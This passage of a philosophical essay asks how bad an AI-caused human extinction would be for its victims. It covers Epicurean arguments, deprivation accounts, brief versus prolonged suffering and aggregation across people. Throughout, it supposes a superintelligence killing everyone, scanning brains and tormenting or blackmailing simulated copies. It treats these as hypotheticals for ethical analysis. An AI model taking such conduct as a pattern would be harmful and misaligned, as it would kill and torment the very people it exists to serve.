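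This comparison assumes the deaths are certain. In practice, people could use a warning to take shelter or try to stop the attack, and many would accept great fear for even a small chance that their children would live.

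## Whether a death without suffering harms the person who dies

Suppose an attack kills a woman of 45 in her sleep, too quickly for her to feel anything, and kills everyone she loves in the same second. Most people would still say that something terrible had happened to her. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that a death like this is not bad at all for the person who dies.

### Epicurus's argument

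In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argues that "death is nothing to us" because good and bad require awareness, and death ends all awareness. He adds that death has not arrived while people are alive, and they no longer exist once it does, so it cannot be bad for the living or the dead.

The letter skips several steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an entry revised in July 2026, fills them in roughly as follows:

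1. The only things that are good or bad for a person in themselves are her pleasant and painful experiences.
2. A person's death is not an experience.
3. So her death is not bad for her in itself.
4. Anything else can be bad for her only if it makes her have something that is bad in itself.
5. A person and her death never exist at the same time, so her death does not make her have any experiences.
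6. So her death is not bad for her through its effects either.
7. Whatever is bad for a person is bad in itself or through its effects.
8. Therefore her death is not bad for her.

Epicurus's argument is about being dead, not dying, so it does not show that dying painfully is harmless. But the sleeping woman experiences neither, so his conclusion covers everything that happens to her. If Yudkowsky's imagined attack were over before anyone could feel it, Epicurus would have to say that it harmed none of the eight billion people it killed.

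Some people say they fear death because the thought of it troubles them now. Epicurus replies that if something causes no distress when it comes, distress about it beforehand is groundless. He does not deny that the fear hurts, and he wrote partly to cure it.

### Lucretius and the time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura* (translated 1916), defends Epicurus by comparing the time after death to the time before birth. People not yet born felt no distress when Carthage's armies marched on Rome and nobody knew who would rule the world. He argues that the dead will be just as unaffected by events, even if the earth is mixed with the sea and the sea with the sky.

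He then compares the time after death to the endless time before birth, which nobody finds horrible. If the two are the same condition, and not existing before birth is nothing to complain of, then neither is not existing after death. He adds that a longer life does not make death any shorter, because a man who died yesterday will be dead for just as long as one who died years ago.

One of Lucretius's consolations would fail in an extinction. He imagines Nature telling an old man to accept death with good grace and make room for his sons, because later generations need the matter he is made of. If everyone died, there would be no later generations. The mirror argument does not depend on later generations, so it would still apply.

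### The deprivation account

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, agrees that being dead is not unpleasant, but thinks death is bad because it takes away the rest of a person's life. He points out that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. He adds that people would not much mind being frozen for three hundred years if they could then resume their lives. In both cases, people care about how much conscious life they get and hardly mind how long they are unconscious.

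Nagel also argues that something can be bad for a person even if they never experience it. If a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, that is a misfortune for him even if he never finds out. People are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. In another example, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented baby. He has everything he now wants, but people pity him because they compare him with the man he was and could still have been.

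Even someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can reject Epicurus's argument, because events can be good or bad for people by preventing experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sedation. Sedation before surgery is good for the patient because it prevents pain, even if it gives no pleasure. If sedation makes someone sleep through a joyful occasion, it is bad for her because of what she misses.

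The deprivation account measures a death by what the person misses. According to the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergstrom (2014), the usual version compares two lives:

harm of a death = value of the life the person would otherwise have had − value of the life the person did have

The philosopher Fred Feldman measures the harm of a death by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. *V*(*s*, *w*) is everything good for a person *s* in a world *w*, minus everything bad for *s* in it. If *s* dies in the actual world *a* and would otherwise have lived on in world *b*, the harm of the death is *V*(*s*, *b*) − *V*(*s*, *a*).

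Take the woman who died in her sleep at 45, and count one unit for each good year. She has had 45 good years. Without the attack, she would have lived to 85 in good health and spirits:

85 − 45 = 40

Suppose a woman dies without seeing it coming or feeling it. Her life so far has been worth 45 units, and she would otherwise have had 40 more good years, worth one unit each. Her death deprives her of those years, so it harms her by 40 units. If the last five of those years would have been bad, at minus one unit each, the longer life would have been worth 45 + 35 − 5 = 75 units, and the harm would be 30. If instead she had been in agony for three seconds before she died, her actual life would be worth slightly less than 45 units, and the harm would be slightly more than 40. How much more depends on how a few seconds of agony compare with years of life.

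The formula also implies that a death can do little or no harm. For example, a patient who dies one day early loses very little if most of that day would have been spent in untreatable pain. Nagel resists this conclusion because he thinks experience is valuable in itself, so life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is implausible, since hardly anyone would choose to stay awake during surgery just for the experience.

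### Infants

Under this formula, the youngest victims lose the most. A newborn who would have had 80 good years loses 80 units, while a woman of 20 who would also have lived to 80 loses 60. But many people think that dying is worse for the woman, who has plans, friendships and some idea of the life she is losing.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan developed the time-relative interest account partly to explain this judgment. In his view, a person's stake in a future good depends on how large the good is and on how closely their mind is connected, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character, to the mind that would enjoy it. A woman of 20 may already be working towards the career she will have at 30, while a newborn has almost no such links with the adult it would become.

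A rough way to model this is to multiply each future good by a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the connection, then add up the results. With an average connection of 0.8, the woman's 60 years count as 48, while with an average of 0.1, the newborn's 80 years count as 8. These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but if the woman's is high enough relative to the newborn's, her loss is greater even though the newborn loses more years.

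A parent may reply that the baby loses a whole life, and that it is strange to count the loss for less because the baby doesn't know about it. The deprivation account doesn't require the 45-year-old to know what she is losing either. McMahan could answer that knowledge matters less than the connection between two stages of a mind, and that the 45-year-old still has her plans and memories while she sleeps. His account also doesn't make it trivial to injure a baby, because an adult will later have to live with the injury, whereas a baby who dies never becomes an adult.

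The connection also weakens over a long life, so a woman of 20 may have less at stake in her seventies than in her thirties. This makes the harm of her death smaller than a simple total of her lost years, but still far from zero. The accounts disagree sharply about how much death would harm the babies killed in an attack, but much less about everyone else.

### When the harm happens

A broken leg is bad for a person while it hurts, but it is hard to name a time when a death without suffering is bad for the person who dies. If a woman dies this way at three in the morning, she is fine until then, and afterward she no longer exists to be worse off.

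The philosopher Julian Lamont holds that death harms a person at the moment she dies, because that is when it ensures she will never have her remaining years. But a harm may come later than the event that makes it certain. Someone who catches flu on Monday and falls ill on Wednesday is worse off on Wednesday, even though the infection made the illness certain on Monday.

Ben Bradley, a leading defender of the deprivation account, thinks that death harms people afterwards. The woman is worse off during the forty years when she would have been enjoying her life, just as a sedated guest is worse off during a party. But the guest still exists during the party, unlike the woman during those years. Past people may be real enough for it to be true that Socrates has no joy today, but it does not follow that he is faring well or badly. A living person who gets nothing good or bad out of an hour has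 a welfare level of zero for that hour, while a bag of concrete has no welfare level at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dead are more like the concrete.

George Pitcher places the harm before death. If the woman wants to see her daughter grow up, her coming death already means this desire will fail, so she is worse off on Monday without knowing it. Pitcher assumes that it is bad for people when their desires fail, whether or not they know about it. If so, an extinction would harm each victim more than an ordinary death would. If only the mother dies, her wish for her daughter to be happy can still come true, but it can't if the attack kills the daughter too.

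Feldman thinks the badness of a death has no date. In Nagel's comparison, Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but not at any particular time, because their lives never overlapped. The formula similarly compares whole lives, so no date is needed for it to be true that the woman's life contains 45 good years and would have contained 85.

Feldman's answer fits the formula best, since a lifetime total does not belong to any one moment. Accepting his answer means giving up the principle that anything that harms people must make them worse off at some time. Epicureans think this principle is too obvious to give up, but their opponents think the case of the sleeping woman is a good reason to do so.

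### Why people do not regret being born late

Lucretius's mirror argument is also a problem for the deprivation account. As Feldman (2011) explains in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, being born late seems to deprive people of the good years they would have had if born earlier, yet nobody is troubled by it. If the woman loses 40 years by dying at 45 instead of 85, she seems to lose just as much by being born 40 years later than she might have been.

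Nagel replies that a person could not have been born much earlier than she was, because anyone born decades before would have been somebody else. He admits that this reply does not satisfy him. Robert Nozick had suggested imagining that people grow from spores that can lie dormant for thousands of years, so that the same spore could hatch early or late. People might regret hatching late, but Nagel thinks they would not feel about it as many people feel about death. Frozen embryos make the example more realistic, since a clinic can store one for a short or long time before pregnancy.

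In 1986 Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer answered Lucretius with Derek Parfit's observation that people care more about their future than their past. Most people would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one this afternoon, and would rather have pleasures ahead of them than behind them. Brueckner and Fischer argued that people therefore mind dying early more than being born late, because an early death takes away future goods.

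This explains the difference in attitude but does not prove that it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people have unfinished projects. A woman who is raising a child or learning the cello needs more time ahead of her to finish, and being born earlier would not help. The past still has some value, since most people who were going to die tomorrow would rather have a thousand glorious years behind them than fifty.

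A defender of the deprivation account could also accept the symmetry and conclude that late birth is a real loss that people happen not to mind. People are often calm about losses they never think about. Lucretius's argument works only if this calm is the correct attitude, and he does not show that it is.

### If something else would have killed the victim anyway

The formula depends on what would have happened otherwise, which may be unclear in a worldwide attack. Suppose one drone kills a man at noon, and another would have killed him a minute later if the first had missed. By the formula, the first drone has deprived him of only one minute of life. If the same is true of every victim, then by the formula nobody seems to have lost very much, even though they all died decades earlier than they would have without the attack.

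In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) treats deaths with more than one sufficient cause as a problem for the deprivation account. The size of the loss depends on how much of the danger one removes when imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the table, the alternative is an ordinary world in which the man would have lived another 40 good years.

| What happens instead | What the man loses by dying at noon |
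|---|---|
| This drone misses, but the next one does not | One minute |
| The attack never takes place, but a rival AI kills everyone two years later | Two years |
| No AI ever attacks | 40 years |
| A safe superintelligence cures ageing | Perhaps centuries |

All of these comparisons can be correct, because each concerns a different event. A single drone deprives the man of one minute of life, while the whole attack deprives him of 40 years if nothing else was going to kill him. To judge whether an instant killing of everyone would harm its victims, one should ask how their lives would have gone without the whole attack.

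If another AI would have killed everyone two years later, each victim loses two years of life to the first attack. The victims are still very unlucky. They lose 40 years because several people or companies built dangerous systems, and the first attack accounts for only part of that loss. The two-year figure is useful to someone deciding whether to stop the first system but not the second, because doing so would give people only two more years.

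The comparison with centuries of life raises a different difficulty, because people miss out on many good things without being harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who decides to give away a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. It is odd to say that this death harmed the intended recipient. Not being a genius doesn't usually count as a harm either. Some philosophers reply that missing a good thing is a misfortune only if the person was reasonably likely to get it, and others say the thing must be important to have. Forty more years are both likely and important for a healthy woman of 45. A cure for ageing would be important, but any estimate of how likely it was depends on guesses about AI.

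A person who loses 40 years of life loses just as much when eight billion other people die too, even though they do no worse than their neighbours. Nagel makes a similar argument about the fact that everyone dies eventually. If all human lives ended in six months of agony, he argues, the agony would be no less unpleasant because everyone went through it.

### The best case for the Epicurean view

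Stephen Rosenbaum, one of the best-known modern defenders of the Epicurean view, argues that something can be bad for a person only if that person can experience it at some time. This principle is weaker than the claim that only felt things are bad. It allows that the man in Nagel's example, whose friends secretly betray him, is harmed, because he could find out. A woman who has died, however, can never find out about the years she lost. Nagel's defenders can change the example so that the man could never discover the betrayal, and many people would still call him unlucky. Rosenbaum's defenders can answer that the man is still alive, so there is someone for the betrayal to affect.

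Epicureans can also point out that the formula shows only that one possible life contains more good than another. Anyone who is not a genius might have had a better life as one, but that doesn't show that they have been harmed. Calling the shortfall a harm requires a further reason, usually that somebody minds the loss or is worse off for a while because of it. When a death is unfelt, nobody minds, and it is hard to find a time when anyone is worse off. Epicurus himself says that the wise choose the most pleasant life over the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food over the largest portion.

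Lucretius, who thinks death is not bad, also explains why it seems bad. When people imagine wild animals tearing at their dead bodies, they unknowingly picture themselves standing nearby and feeling sorry, though no second self will be there to mourn. Nagel doubts that this is the source of people's fear. People who dread death do not usually dread a night of deep sleep, even though nobody can imagine either being dead or being unconscious from the inside.

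The hardest question for Epicureans is whether a rescue benefits the person rescued. Suppose a guard can switch off a drone before it kills a sleeping woman who has no family and would feel nothing. An Epicurean can give the guard several reasons to act, such as the woman's rights or her usefulness to others. Most people would add that the guard should do it for her sake. The Epicurean must either deny that saving her life does anything for her or agree that it does, because she will enjoy the years she gains. Agreeing means accepting that living on is better for her than dying, which is nearly everything the deprivation account claims.

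This is a strong reason to prefer the deprivation account, but it does not solve the puzzle about timing. Rubio (2021) rejects the deprivation account and the main alternatives to it. He argues that every theory on which death is bad because of what it leads to has the same flaw, and that theories on which death is bad in itself fail for other reasons. Someone could accept these arguments and still believe that death is bad for people, while admitting that nobody has yet explained why.

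### Killing as a wrong

Epicureans can condemn a painless killing, because an act can wrong someone without harming her. It wrongs her if it violates what others owe her, even if it doesn't make her life go worse.

Suppose a woman refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and then faints. A doctor gives it to her anyway, saves her life and never tells her. If she goes on to have 40 good years, the doctor has done her a great deal of good. Many people would say that he has also wronged her, because the decision was hers. The wrong does not depend on her feeling anything at the time or learning about it later.

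If people have a right to decide whether their own lives continue, then someone who kills them without their consent violates that right, however quickly they die and however much life they lose. A person with one minute left to live has the same right as a person with 40 years left, so the fact that someone else would soon have killed the victim does not excuse the killing.

Wrongs are also easier to place in time than harms, since a killer acts while the victim is alive. Philosophers disagree about whether people who are already dead can be wronged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Partridge thought that later acts could wrong the dead but not harm them, while James Stacey Taylor, another modern Epicurean, argues that they can do neither. Nagel thinks that breaking a promise made to a dying man injures him, even if he has already died. An attack on living people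 wrongs them whichever of these views is right.

A critic may ask what the right is for if death takes nothing from the victim. An Epicurean could answer that people would live in fear if painless killing were allowed, and that freedom from fear is a large part of a good life. That answer covers ordinary murder, but not an attack that nobody foresees and nobody survives, because it would frighten no one. For such an attack, the Epicurean needs to say instead that the right protects people's control over their own lives. The transfusion case suggests that such a right can exist even where force would benefit the person.

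A wrong also requires someone who can do wrong. An earthquake kills people without wronging them, and the same might be true of a superintelligence that could not understand or act on moral reasons. But the people who built it may have wronged everyone else if they knew it could kill everyone and went ahead without asking, even if they never meant anyone to die.

### Copied and scanned victims

Epicurus and his critics both assume that death ends the victim's experience, but an AI might be able to continue it. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead, and an AI could perhaps run such a scan as a working mind.

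*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses a related danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. An AI could simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroy them. It might also mistreat such minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail someone who cared about them. The simulated people need not be copies of anyone, but scans of real brains could help an AI make them realistic.

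For a victim to go on suffering in this way, five things would have to be true:

1. The scan records enough of the brain to reproduce the person's mind. An attack that destroyed the brain would leave nothing to scan, unless the AI had made a scan earlier.
2. The AI runs the scan. A scan in storage has no experiences.
3. The running copy is conscious. Nobody knows whether a computer simulation of a brain would be.
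4. The copy's experiences are bad. An AI could give it a pleasant life, or a dull one.
5. The copy is the same person as the victim, and not a new person with the victim's memories.

Lucretius considered something like the last condition two thousand years ago. He supposed that the matter of a dead body might one day come back together exactly as it was, alive again. He argued that even this would not concern the person who had died, because death had broken the continuity of their memory. A brain scan would be designed to preserve that continuity, so his reason may not apply to it.

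Philosophers who think people are human animals would say the woman died when the animal did, and the copy is somebody else. If she is instead the continuing pattern of her memories and character, it is more plausible that the copy is her. McMahan thinks persons are distinct from their organisms and could in principle outlive them, though this never happens in fact. But an AI could run two copies at once, and their lives would soon diverge. They cannot both be the woman, since they are not the same person, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

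If the copies are conscious but are not the victims, their suffering is just as real, but it belongs to new minds that remember the victims' lives and probably believe they are the victims. The attack would then have caused that suffering without making death any worse for the people it killed.

If the copy is the woman herself, Epicurus's argument no longer applies to her, because the event that killed her body does not end her experiences. The deprivation formula still works, but the copy's life counts as part of the life she had. Ten good years in a simulation would reduce her loss from 40 units to 30. Ten bad years, at minus one unit each, would raise it to 50, and torment could raise it much further. Sotala and Gloor note that people commonly regard long torture followed by death as worse than death alone.

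A fast attack would not prevent this kind of suffering. Even if a person died without feeling anything, a copy of them could begin to suffer a year later and continue suffering for as long as the AI had a use for it.

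## How much brief suffering counts

Someone who stays conscious for ten seconds after a fatal injury may spend all ten in severe pain. That would be a horrible end, but many people have been in pain for longer with a cramp in the leg. The simplest way to measure such suffering is to multiply its intensity by its duration and add up the results for all the victims:

total suffering = intensity × duration, added over everyone who suffers

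If the intensity is the same for everyone, only the time needs adding. A convenient unit is the person-year, which is one person suffering for a year or two people suffering for six months each. For a world of roughly 8.2 billion people:

- ten seconds each comes to 82 billion seconds, or about 2,600 person-years;
- three days each comes to 24.6 billion days, or about 67 million person-years.

The second total is about 26,000 times the first, because three days is about 26,000 times as long as ten seconds.

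That ratio matters to anyone who is unsure how the deaths would happen. A forecaster might think that if an AI killed everyone, there would be a 90% chance of instant, painless deaths and a 10% chance of deaths lasting three days (72 hours). She should then expect an average of 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 hours of suffering per person, or about 6.7 million person-years in all. All of that expected suffering comes from the outcome she thinks unlikely. The average is useful for comparing risks, though nobody would suffer for exactly 7.2 hours in either case.

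If the fast deaths took ten seconds instead of being instant, they would add only nine seconds to the average (0.9 × 10). The slow deaths would contribute most of the expected suffering unless their probability fell below about one in 26,000. These probabilities are invented, but few people could be that confident a superintelligence would kill quickly, since most published scenarios include deaths that take hours or longer.

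### Three days of dying and forty lost years

The victims also lose the rest of their lives, which on the deprivation account is what makes death bad for them. Forty years is 14,610 days, so for three days of dying to be as bad as losing 40 good years, each of those days would have to be about 4,900 times as bad as a good day is good. If dying took ten seconds, they would have to be about 126 million times as bad as ten good seconds are good.

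The size of the population makes no difference here, because each victim would both suffer and lose years.

If each of the three days were 4,900 times as bad as a good day is good, a patient who went through them, recovered fully and then had 40 good years would get no overall benefit from surviving. Most people who have come through a few terrible days in hospital would probably disagree. But the figure depends heavily on how much life the victim had left. For a man of 90 who would otherwise have had one more good month, it is only ten, and the three days could easily be worse for him than losing that month.

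The calculation assumes that twice as much time in pain is twice as bad, and that this time should be measured by the clock. It also assumes that enough good can balance any suffering, and that a second at the end of life counts the same as any other. The worldwide totals depend on the further assumption that one person's pain can be added to another's.

### Whether longer pain is worse

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, the volunteers held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. Most found the extra 30 seconds painful, though less so than the first 60. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the longer one.

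By the simplest measure, total pain, this was a mistake. Say the pain was 8 units per second at 14 °C and then fell steadily to 4 over the last 30 seconds, averaging 6. The short trial then contained 60 × 8 = 480 units of pain, and the long one contained 480 + (30 × 6) = 660.

The volunteers' choice fits the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge a past experience by its worst and last moments. Averaging the two gives 8 for the short trial and (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 for the long one, so the long trial seems better in memory. According to *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, duration has little effect on how people remember unpleasant experiences. If it had equally little effect on how bad the experiences were, three days of dying might be hardly worse than ten seconds.

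But the rule describes memory, and people who die cannot look back on their deaths. If memory misled the volunteers into choosing more pain, the sum of the pain is still the better measure. If what matters to a person is how an experience is remembered, the volunteers chose well, but this gives no reason to treat a slow death as brief, because the victims will not remember it. Anyone who thinks only remembered pain matters would have to say that the victims' pain does not matter, and neither does the pain of surgical patients who signal it through the isolated forearm and then forget it.

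Memory could also make a long death harder to endure as it goes on. A woman on her third day of breathlessness remembers the first two and may dread a fourth, so the same physical distress may feel worse than it did at first. Alternatively, exhaustion may make her notice it less. A death that takes ten seconds leaves little time for either change.

Pain that lasts twice as long may therefore not cause exactly twice the suffering, but the comparison holds even if the relationship is quite far from proportional. If suffering grew only with the square root of its duration, pain would have to last four times as long to be twice as bad, and three days of it would still be about 160 times as bad as ten seconds. With a 10% chance of slow deaths, they would still account for most of the expected suffering.

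### Seconds that feel longer

If fear really slowed people's experience of time, a fast attack would involve much more suffering than its duration suggests. The free-fall experiment described earlier is evidence against such slowing, because the volunteers saw no faster than usual during the fall and only afterwards judged that their own falls had lasted 36% longer than other people's. Stetson and colleagues suggest that a frightening event leaves more detailed memories, so it seems longer in retrospect.

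Not everyone accepts this. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley 2014) describes four possible explanations for why time seems to slow under extreme stress: the senses take in more, the brain samples more of what they take in, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores more of it. Arstila and Phillips reject the first and last and argue that the brain works faster. If they are right, three seconds of terror could contain more experience than three ordinary seconds. The free-fall result does not rule this out, because a person might think faster without seeing faster. The volunteers also knew there was a net below them, so they may have been less afraid than people facing death.

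Studies have produced mixed results on whether time seems to slow under threat. *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* describes an early experiment in which people tended to overestimate the time between two clicks when an electric shock followed. The design could not separate the effect of expecting the shock from that of receiving it. The sports review *The mind's clock in sport* reports that novice skydivers who felt more fear remembered their jumps as longer, while those who felt more excitement remembered them as shorter. But *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* found no slowing from fear, and found that anxiety, the more relevant state for someone waiting for an attack, made time seem to go faster.

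None of these effects is large enough to make a fast death feel as long as a slow one. Even if the extra 36% were real experience, ten seconds would become 13.6, and the worldwide total would rise from 2,600 person-years to about 3,500. A mind running ten times as fast would bring the total to 26,000. For ten seconds to feel like three days, time would have to seem to slow by a factor of about 26,000, far more than these researchers propose.

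### Extreme suffering

The intensity of suffering is much harder to measure than its duration, and it could change the results far more. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) reports that the philosopher Larry Temkin gives hangnail pain a score of 1, an uncomfortable limp 11 and excruciating torture 100. On this scale, if each step makes the pain 20% weaker and last twice as long, ten steps turn two days of torture into a limp that lasts 5.6 years.

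By the simplest measure, the torture adds up to 2 × 100 = 200 units and the limp to roughly 2,048 × 11, or more than 22,000. Temkin still thinks the torture is worse, and many people would agree.

Norcross replies that the scale is wrong. He once limped while recovering from torn ligaments, and he thinks the original injury hurt far more than nine times as much as the limp. He has no doubt that a torturer could cause many times more pain than that. He thinks multiplying intensity by duration can still give the right answer if the numbers for the worst pains are high enough. For the two to involve equal suffering in total, the torture would have to be about a thousand times as intense as the limp. But someone who accepts ratios like that has less reason to dismiss the figure of 4,900 as absurd.

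Some writers go further and deny that any amount of happiness can outweigh the most extreme suffering. Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, argues that relieving suffering is morally more important than promoting happiness. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* names him, along with Leighton, Tomasik, Gloor and Vinding, among those who think that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first. People who hold this view can still think that happiness outweighs milder suffering, such as a toothache.

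Under lexical priority, no number of good years could outweigh extreme suffering. If ten seconds of dying counted as extreme, dividing 14,610 days by three would therefore be pointless. But a few seconds may not count. People often call suffering unbearable when they cannot stand any more of it, and it is unclear whether that can be true of pain that has only just begun. A defender of lexical priority could answer that agony is as intense in its first second as in its thousandth.

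A related view holds that no amount of well-being can counterbalance a certain level of lifetime suffering, as Southan explains in *Summary*, an outline of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*. Someone who dies in agony after 45 happy years has probably not suffered that much in her lifetime, so this view may give her last ten seconds no special importance. A child who has known little except war and hunger might be closer to that level.

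Lexical views need a threshold where extreme suffering begins. If one pain is just above the threshold and another just below it, ten seconds of the first would be worse than a million years of the second, even if the person could hardly tell them apart. A defender may reply that the threshold is vague, or that it covers a range of intensities. That makes it less abrupt, but somewhere in the range a tiny change in pain still has to matter enormously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay on ways to divide mild discomfort from unbearable suffering, and several replies to critics.

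Ordinary choices are also hard to reconcile with lexical priority. A man who drives to a concert accepts a very small chance of dying slowly in a crash. If extreme suffering outranks every ordinary good, the concert does not seem to justify that risk. He may not have thought about the risk, but many people would make the same choice after considering it.

Another criticism is that natural selection produced people's sense that suffering matters more than happiness, so it deserves little trust. The reasoning, as Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* explains, is that an animal usually loses more potential offspring to a deadly injury than it gains from one success, such as mating. But evolution could have produced this sense by making the worst pains more intense than any pleasure. If it did, people who think agony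 is worse than joy is good would be right about their own experiences.

Norcross has a different reason to doubt intuitions about extreme pain. Another version of Temkin's example compares two years of torture with a hangnail that lasts 32 million years. Most people think the torture is worse. But scaled to an 80-year life, two years out of 32 million is 2.6 minutes, or about ten seconds of torture every five years. Norcross thinks such a life would clearly not seem worse than one with a constant hangnail. If he is right, people do think a mild but lasting pain can outweigh a few seconds of agony. Someone who gives agony lexical priority could reply that people underrate it because it is over so soon.

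### Adding up different people's pain

If an attack hurt everyone for ten seconds, their suffering would total 2,600 years, but no one would experience that total. The American philosopher John Taurek thought this was a reason not to add up different people's suffering at all.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either five strangers or a sixth, who needs all of it. He would flip a coin to give each person an even chance, even if there were fifty people on one side. Each of the five would lose only his own life, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as the sixth person's. He thinks the same about pain. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and "suffering is not additive in this way."

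A person can agree with Taurek and still prefer the fast attack to the slow one. Each victim would be better off suffering for ten seconds than for three days, so comparing the attacks one person at a time gives the same answer as adding up everyone's suffering.

The dispute matters when sparing some people means letting others suffer. An engineer who cannot stop an attack might still be able to spare either everyone on Earth one second of pain or a single trapped miner three weeks of equally intense pain. One second for each of 8.2 billion people is about 260 person-years, more than 4,000 times the miner's total. By the simplest measure, she should spare everyone the one second. Taurek would say she should compare the miner's three weeks with one person's one second, and that the number of people gives her no reason to favor the larger group.

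The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a similar example, quoted in Bertram's (2006) blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment in a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, during a World Cup match with an hour left. Waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows people to object to a moral principle only on the basis of its implications for them as individuals, and no viewer can complain of anything as bad as Jones's shocks.

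A billion viewers would miss about 28,500 person-years of football. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's judgment, though he makes the point as a joke. One of his readers notes that Jones would suffer a harm, while the viewers would only miss a pleasure. The example may therefore show that harms matter more than benefits, rather than that the number of people affected doesn't matter. Brief pains are harms, so they make a better test. Many people would probably still free Jones if doing so gave everyone on Earth a one-second sting, but they might hesitate if it gave everyone a second of agony.

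The case against adding up suffering across people is weaker when everyone is about equally badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Derek Parfit in which everyone faces 100 days of pain, and doctors can spare either one person all 100 days or everyone ten days. If the doctors may compare only one individual's claim with another's, they should help the one person, which Parfit thinks is clearly false. A slow attack could present the same kind of choice. Sparing one victim all 72 hours would help that person more than sparing everyone one hour would help any individual, but sparing everyone one hour would prevent about 935,000 person-years of suffering.

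Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, also questions one of Taurek's premises. Taurek thinks that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and that a bystander who could save either may therefore save the arm too. Parfit asks whether some difference between the man and the bystander would oblige the bystander to save the life. An obvious difference is that the bystander would not be giving up his own arm. The sacrifices people may refuse to make for others may have little bearing on whom an outsider should help.

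Unlike Taurek, Norcross argues that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Hardly anyone believes that one mild ankle sprain is worse than billions of mild headaches, so enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can presumably outweigh a broken ankle. If the chain continues through worse injuries up to death, and if A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some number of headaches is worse than one death. A similar chain could lead to the conclusion that enough one-second pains are worse than three weeks of agony.

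The chain has a gap, however. Each step needs enough of the smaller harm to outweigh many cases of the greater one, and showing that it can outweigh one case does not establish that. If each extra headache adds a little less badness than the one before, the total for any number of headaches might never exceed 10 units. Headaches could then outweigh one sprain worth 8 units but not two worth 16 in total, so the chain would break at that step.

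A ceiling like this could support the claim that the first million one-second pains matter and the next billion hardly do. It would also mean that the pain of a man in Peru counted for less because many people in China were in pain too, even though he felt it just as much. People who, like Taurek, care about each victim separately would have reason to object.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, also argues for his conclusion from small risks. Most people would run a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a bad headache lasting a day. If five million people each did so, about five would be expected to die. One certain death is better than about five expected deaths, so if these comparisons can be chained together, one death is also better than five million headaches. He compares this with speed limits. Most people accept that governments need not impose a 50 mph limit,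 even though it would save lives and its main drawback would be inconvenience.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how bad ten seconds of pain would be. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens life by about 21 minutes on average. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion victims would have accepted that risk, but no greater one, to avoid the ten seconds. The pain would then be about as bad in total as 8,200 deaths. That is a great deal of suffering, but the attack would cause a million times as many deaths. Even if people would accept a risk a hundred times as high, the pain would be equivalent to 820,000 deaths, or one for every 10,000 people killed. Someone who believes that preventing extreme suffering matters more than any amount of other good would reject trading pain against a risk of death in this way.

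### The last moments of a life

A terrible death can seem to spoil a good life in a way that an equally terrible week at the age of 30 does not. In a 1991 essay, the American philosopher David Velleman argued that the value of a life is not simply the sum of its moments. Most people would prefer a life that begins in misery and steadily improves to one that begins happily and gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of happiness.

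Velleman's explanation is that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. If a couple learn from the bad years of their marriage and go on to be happy together, those years were not wasted. If they divorce and each finds happiness with someone else, the same bad years may have been for nothing.

On this account, the last part of a life can matter more than its short length suggests, but only because of how it relates to what came before. Ten seconds of pain from an unforeseen attack would have little connection with the victim's marriage, work or friendships, so it would hardly change what those things had meant. Dying over three days would leave more time for events that could change it. A man might abandon his family in a panic, or spend his last hours looking after a neighbour's children. A slow death could therefore make a life worse or better in ways that the amount of pain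 does not capture.

A sceptic could reply that a good ending makes the whole seem better in retrospect, and that this explains both why people prefer lives that improve and why Kahneman's volunteers preferred the longer trial. Velleman's marriage example is harder to dismiss this way, because both versions end happily.

### Numbness to large numbers

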